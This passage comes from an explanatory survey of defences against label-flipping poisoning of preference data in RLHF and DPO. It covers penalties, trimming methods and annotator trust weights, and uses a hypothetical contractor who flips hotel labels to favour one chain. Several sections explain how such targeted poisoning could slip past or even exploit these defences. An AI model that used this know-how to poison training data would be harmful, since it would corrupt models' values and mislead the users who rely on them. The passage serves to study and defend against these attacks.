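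A 30% attack is also much larger than most developers need to worry about. Yang and colleagues tried targeted attacks of 5% to 30% on smaller samples from SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, measuring drift as divergence over two replies per prompt. At 5%, ordinary DPO drifted by 0.010 to 0.015, while every method with the penalty drifted by 0.023 to 0.039, so the defence did more harm than the attack. At 30%, the penalty clearly helped. On HH-RLHF, for example, it cut the drift from 0.120 to 0.072, and adding trimming brought it to 0.071.

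Choosing K is difficult too. The guarantee fails if the attacker makes more than K flips, but a high K discards good data. When the researchers set K to 30% of a clean dataset, the policy drifted by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. They also tested different values of K against a targeted attack on 20% of the labels, using the clean policy to pick the best value. Without the penalty, Trim-K did best by removing nothing in eight of nine runs.

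Trim-K would probably not help the travel company either. If two replies differ in little more than the name of the hotel, their features are close together and the pair's impact score is low. Trim-K would then keep all the poisoned pairs and remove pairs whose replies differ greatly, such as a refusal and a reply giving a singer's home address. Pairs like these are often the clearest comparisons in a dataset.

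### Trimming the least likely labels

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow a stronger attacker, who can inspect the data and then alter up to a share ε of the comparisons, including the features of the responses as well as the labels. Their method first limits the damage from altered features, then fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood:

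1. Fit a reward model.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons whose labels the model finds most likely.
3. Refit on those comparisons, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

A robust reinforcement-learning algorithm then computes the policy. When the data cover the possible behaviours less evenly, the method also builds a set of plausible reward functions and chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable one.

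Mandal and colleagues bound the true reward lost relative to a target policy. The bound is nearly proportional to ε if the data cover every direction of the feature space well. Under two other coverage conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. At ε = 1%, these roots are 0.10 and 0.32, so even a small attack may cause a large loss when coverage is poor. The square-root bound also grows with the number of features to the power 3/2. That factor alone is about 7,500 for the 384 features in the SHP experiment, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for predicting its size.

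The developer must know ε and the features in advance, and both the reward and the way actions lead to new situations must be linear in those features. The guarantee also applies only to average reward, so a travel assistant that gave bad advice about one hotel chain and good advice on everything else could satisfy it.

On the travel company's data, trimming could even make the attack more effective. After the first fit, the model scores the chain higher, and the 500 honest hotel labels are the least likely in the dataset. With ε = 2%, the method can discard 2,000 comparisons, so it removes all 500, and every remaining hotel label favours the chain.

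Trimming labels can also remove the votes of honest minorities when there is no attack. Suppose 3% of annotators use screen readers and prefer replies without tables, while everyone else prefers replies with them. A developer who trims 5% of the labels may delete every vote from the screen reader users.

Trimming also removes ordinary disagreement. On a pair with a true margin of 2, about 88 of 100 honest annotators choose the better reply and 12 the other. Dropping the ten least likely votes changes the count to 88 to 2 and raises the fitted margin from 2 to 3.8. Trimmed likelihood therefore exaggerates margins on clean data, as R³M does.

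### Learning whom to trust

A developer who knows which annotator supplied each label can look for hostile annotators instead of suspicious labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present TriTrust-PBRL, which learns one reward function for everyone and a trust value α for each annotator. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is

σ(α(r(A) − r(B)))

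When α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator answers at random, α stays near zero and their labels have almost no influence. If an annotator reverses every label, α becomes negative, and each of their votes for B counts as evidence for A. The method can therefore learn from a hostile annotator's labels, which a filter could at best discard.

It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which annotators are hostile, because reversing the signs of the reward function and every trust value leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start every trust value slightly above zero and assume that most annotators are reliable.

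They tested this on simulated robots with four annotators, one of whom reversed every label. On a task where an arm sweeps an object into a target area, TriTrust-PBRL did almost as well as training on the true reward, and PEBBLE failed. RIME and Heo, Lee and colleagues' mixup method did better than PEBBLE but worse than TriTrust-PBRL throughout training. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL again did better than the other methods but worse than training on the true reward.

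Another test, on a walking task, varied the number of comparisons and the mix of five annotators. The table shows the robot's final return.

| Annotators | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reliable | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 reliable, 1 hostile | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 reliable, 2 hostile | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 reliable, 1 hostile, 2 random | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
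| 2 reliable, 3 hostile | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

With three reliable annotators and two hostile ones, the method recovers fully, but only after several thousand comparisons. When most annotators are hostile, more data makes the result worse, presumably because the model learns the reversed reward more accurately. With two random annotators, the return collapses at 10,000 comparisons, which is unexpected given how the method works, because reliable annotators still outnumber the hostile one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can lead the robot to collect unhelpful data.

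Theory also supports keeping each annotator's labels separate. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study several sources whose preference probabilities may each deviate from the ideal by a total of ω over training. They prove that some loss proportional to ω is unavoidable in the worst case. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can multiply that loss by the square root of the number of training rounds, which is a factor of 100 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Their algorithm weights the comparisons and avoids this extra factor.

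Trust values work best against annotators who are always hostile, but the hotel contractor is hostile only about one chain. If the contractor labelled 20,000 of the travel company's comparisons and reversed only the 2,000 about the chain, the other 90% would be correct, so the trust value would stay positive and the model would learn from the false labels as if they were correct. Hosseini and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting trust vary with the situation. The model could then assign the contractor low trust on hotels alone, provided it gave more weight to the other annotators' 500 hotel labels than to the contractor's 2,000.
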